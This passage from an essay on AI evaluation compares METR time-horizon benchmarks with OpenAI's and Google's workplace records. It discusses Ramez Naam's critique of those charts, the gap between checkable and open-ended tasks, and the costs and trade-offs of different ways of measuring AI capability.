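AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research much, because code is only part of the job. If a task takes up a share f of the working time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

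1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster, the researcher works only about 1.3 times as fast overall. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher would work only about 1.43 times as fast. OpenAI similarly expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit the pace.

### Is the benchmark horizon 33 times too long?

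The technology writer Ramez Naam used the labs' records to criticize time-horizon charts. Naam estimated the workplace horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

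Those ratios imply benchmark horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google. Naam estimated both from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that five points double the horizon, and METR measured neither. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that figure would make the ratios 15 and 27, although newer models have probably passed it.

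METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, while workplace tasks, as Lee points out, are often tied to other tasks and their goals may change along the way. A researcher who expects to steer an agent may also start with a vague request, and the agent then fails a task that the researcher hasn't fully described.

Vague requests lower a model's 80% horizon proportionally more than its 50% horizon. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of eight hours on sound tasks and a steepness of 1 on METR's curve. Its 80% horizon is two hours. If 15% of its tasks are impossible at any length, it has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls to 5.6 hours. Naam was therefore right to make an adjustment, and the size of that adjustment matters, though Naam reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change the overall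 conclusions much.

The human completion times were also obtained differently. METR timed people new to the code, whereas OpenAI estimated its times. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who works on the code every day, they will be shorter for the same job. Naam acknowledges that experts can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. When METR compared contractors with maintainers, the contractors took up to 18 times as long, and dividing by 18 would shrink the gaps to about two.

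The measurements also differ in what counts as success. METR scores its main tests with a program, whereas OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether an agent met a researcher's request without help. A researcher may reject work that passes a program's checks. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of real projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected about half. At that rate, a model that scored 80% on the benchmark would have only about 40% of its fixes accepted.

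Together these differences could plausibly account for most of the 33-fold gap. But anyone planning real work with the chart would still be badly wrong to read "nine hours" as nine hours of their own team's work.

#### From level to growth

Naam's second claim, about the pace of improvement, needs separate evidence because a constant gap would not affect the doubling time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, workplaces would trail the benchmark by a year and a half.

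Naam argues that the gap is in fact widening, based on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check. If each group of tasks sits at its geometric midpoint (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), METR's curve passes through both points in each month with these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
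| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the workplace horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, it hardly grew. Naam's claim therefore holds at 80%, the rate Naam chose, but much less well at 50%, the rate METR usually reports. The gap between the two horizons is also smaller at 50%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the workplace horizon implied for October, and unfamiliarity with the code could explain a gap of that size by itself.

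The 80% figures in this check are shaky, because they extend a curve far beyond two points that both lie below 50%. Impossible requests among the tasks could also produce the pattern. As models improve, the success rate on short tasks reaches the limit that such requests impose while the rate on long tasks keeps rising, so the fitted curve flattens and its 80% point barely moves. But an employer would also see reliability grow slowly if agents were learning to attempt longer jobs without becoming more dependable on short ones. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes, with the impossible requests removed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

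### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

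There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning, the likely cause of the 2024 speed-up, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America notes. METR's results are consistent with this explanation, with horizons of more than a day on one kind of task and no useful designs on the other.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because that would require a rate of progress on both sides, and for open-ended tasks we have only a change from one verbal rating to another. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months, so progress has clearly not been limited to tasks written for automatic scoring. But much of that research work is coding, where a quick test often shows whether the result works.

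The underlying disagreement is about how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. If it carries over after a delay, benchmark trends are an early sign of progress in open-ended work. If it mostly doesn't, benchmark scores could keep rising steeply for years while people still make most of the important judgements. Evaluators could find out by having the same experts rate old and new models' answers together, without knowing which model wrote which. They would have to save the old answers, which costs almost nothing, and pay for the experts' time in each new round of ratings.

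The claim about organisations has more support. Google's agents wrote most of its code, but the company could not detect a significant speedup in its research. This is one company's judgement over a few months, and a faster lab might produce different evidence.

### What the extra money buys

| Method | Cost | Delay | Comparable across labs? | Closeness to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark, one try | Cents to about $2,000 a model | Hours | Yes, with the same settings | Low |
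| Repeated and varied questions | The same, times the number of tries | Hours to days | Yes, with the same number of tries | Low, but it exposes unreliable answers |
| Agent benchmark | Up to about $10,000 a run, sometimes more | Days | Yes, with the same scaffold and budget | Moderate |
| Time horizon | About 1,000 runs a model, plus the human timing | One to two weeks once the tasks exist | Yes, if one evaluator tests every model | Moderate |
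| Open-ended tasks judged by experts | Hours of expert time for each batch of answers | Weeks | Only with the same judges and standards | Fairly high |
| Controlled trial | Tens of thousands of dollars | Months | Rarely | High, for the people and tools in the trial |
| Records of real work | Modest for the lab, but outsiders have no access | Weeks to months | Hardly at all | Highest |

Workplace records are informative because they come from a lab's own staff, code and standards, but these differ between labs. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that agents finished alone, while Google's 11.9% is the share of code changes that staff handed over completely, so we can't tell from these numbers which company has the better agents.

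If the labs agreed on shared tasks, definitions of success and ways of estimating human time, their results would be comparable. But they would have built another benchmark, and it would no longer describe the work each lab does. They could still standardise their reporting by publishing success rates for the same lengths and kinds of task, counting interventions in the same way and stating how many outcomes were uncertain. Readers could then at least compare how quickly each lab's results change.

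Costlier measurements can also make benchmarks more useful. An evaluator could measure a few models both ways, learn how benchmark scores have corresponded to results in practice, and use the benchmark alone for the next model. METR is studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world effects. The evaluator would need to recheck the relation regularly, because developers can train for the benchmark and people change how they use the tools.

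A cheap benchmark score is enough for many decisions. A company choosing among 20 models doesn't need to run a trial of each. Pay in METR's first trial came to about $74,000, and 20 trials at that price would cost roughly $1.5 million. If the company used benchmarks to narrow the field to two, the trials would cost about $150,000, and the main risk would be that the benchmarks had eliminated a model that suited its work. Benchmarks also work well for checking whether an update or a new hosting service has made a model worse, since the evaluator can keep everything else the same. But to decide whether an agent may change production code without review, the company would need a record of the agent's mistakes on that code, including how often a person caught them and what the mistakes would have cost.
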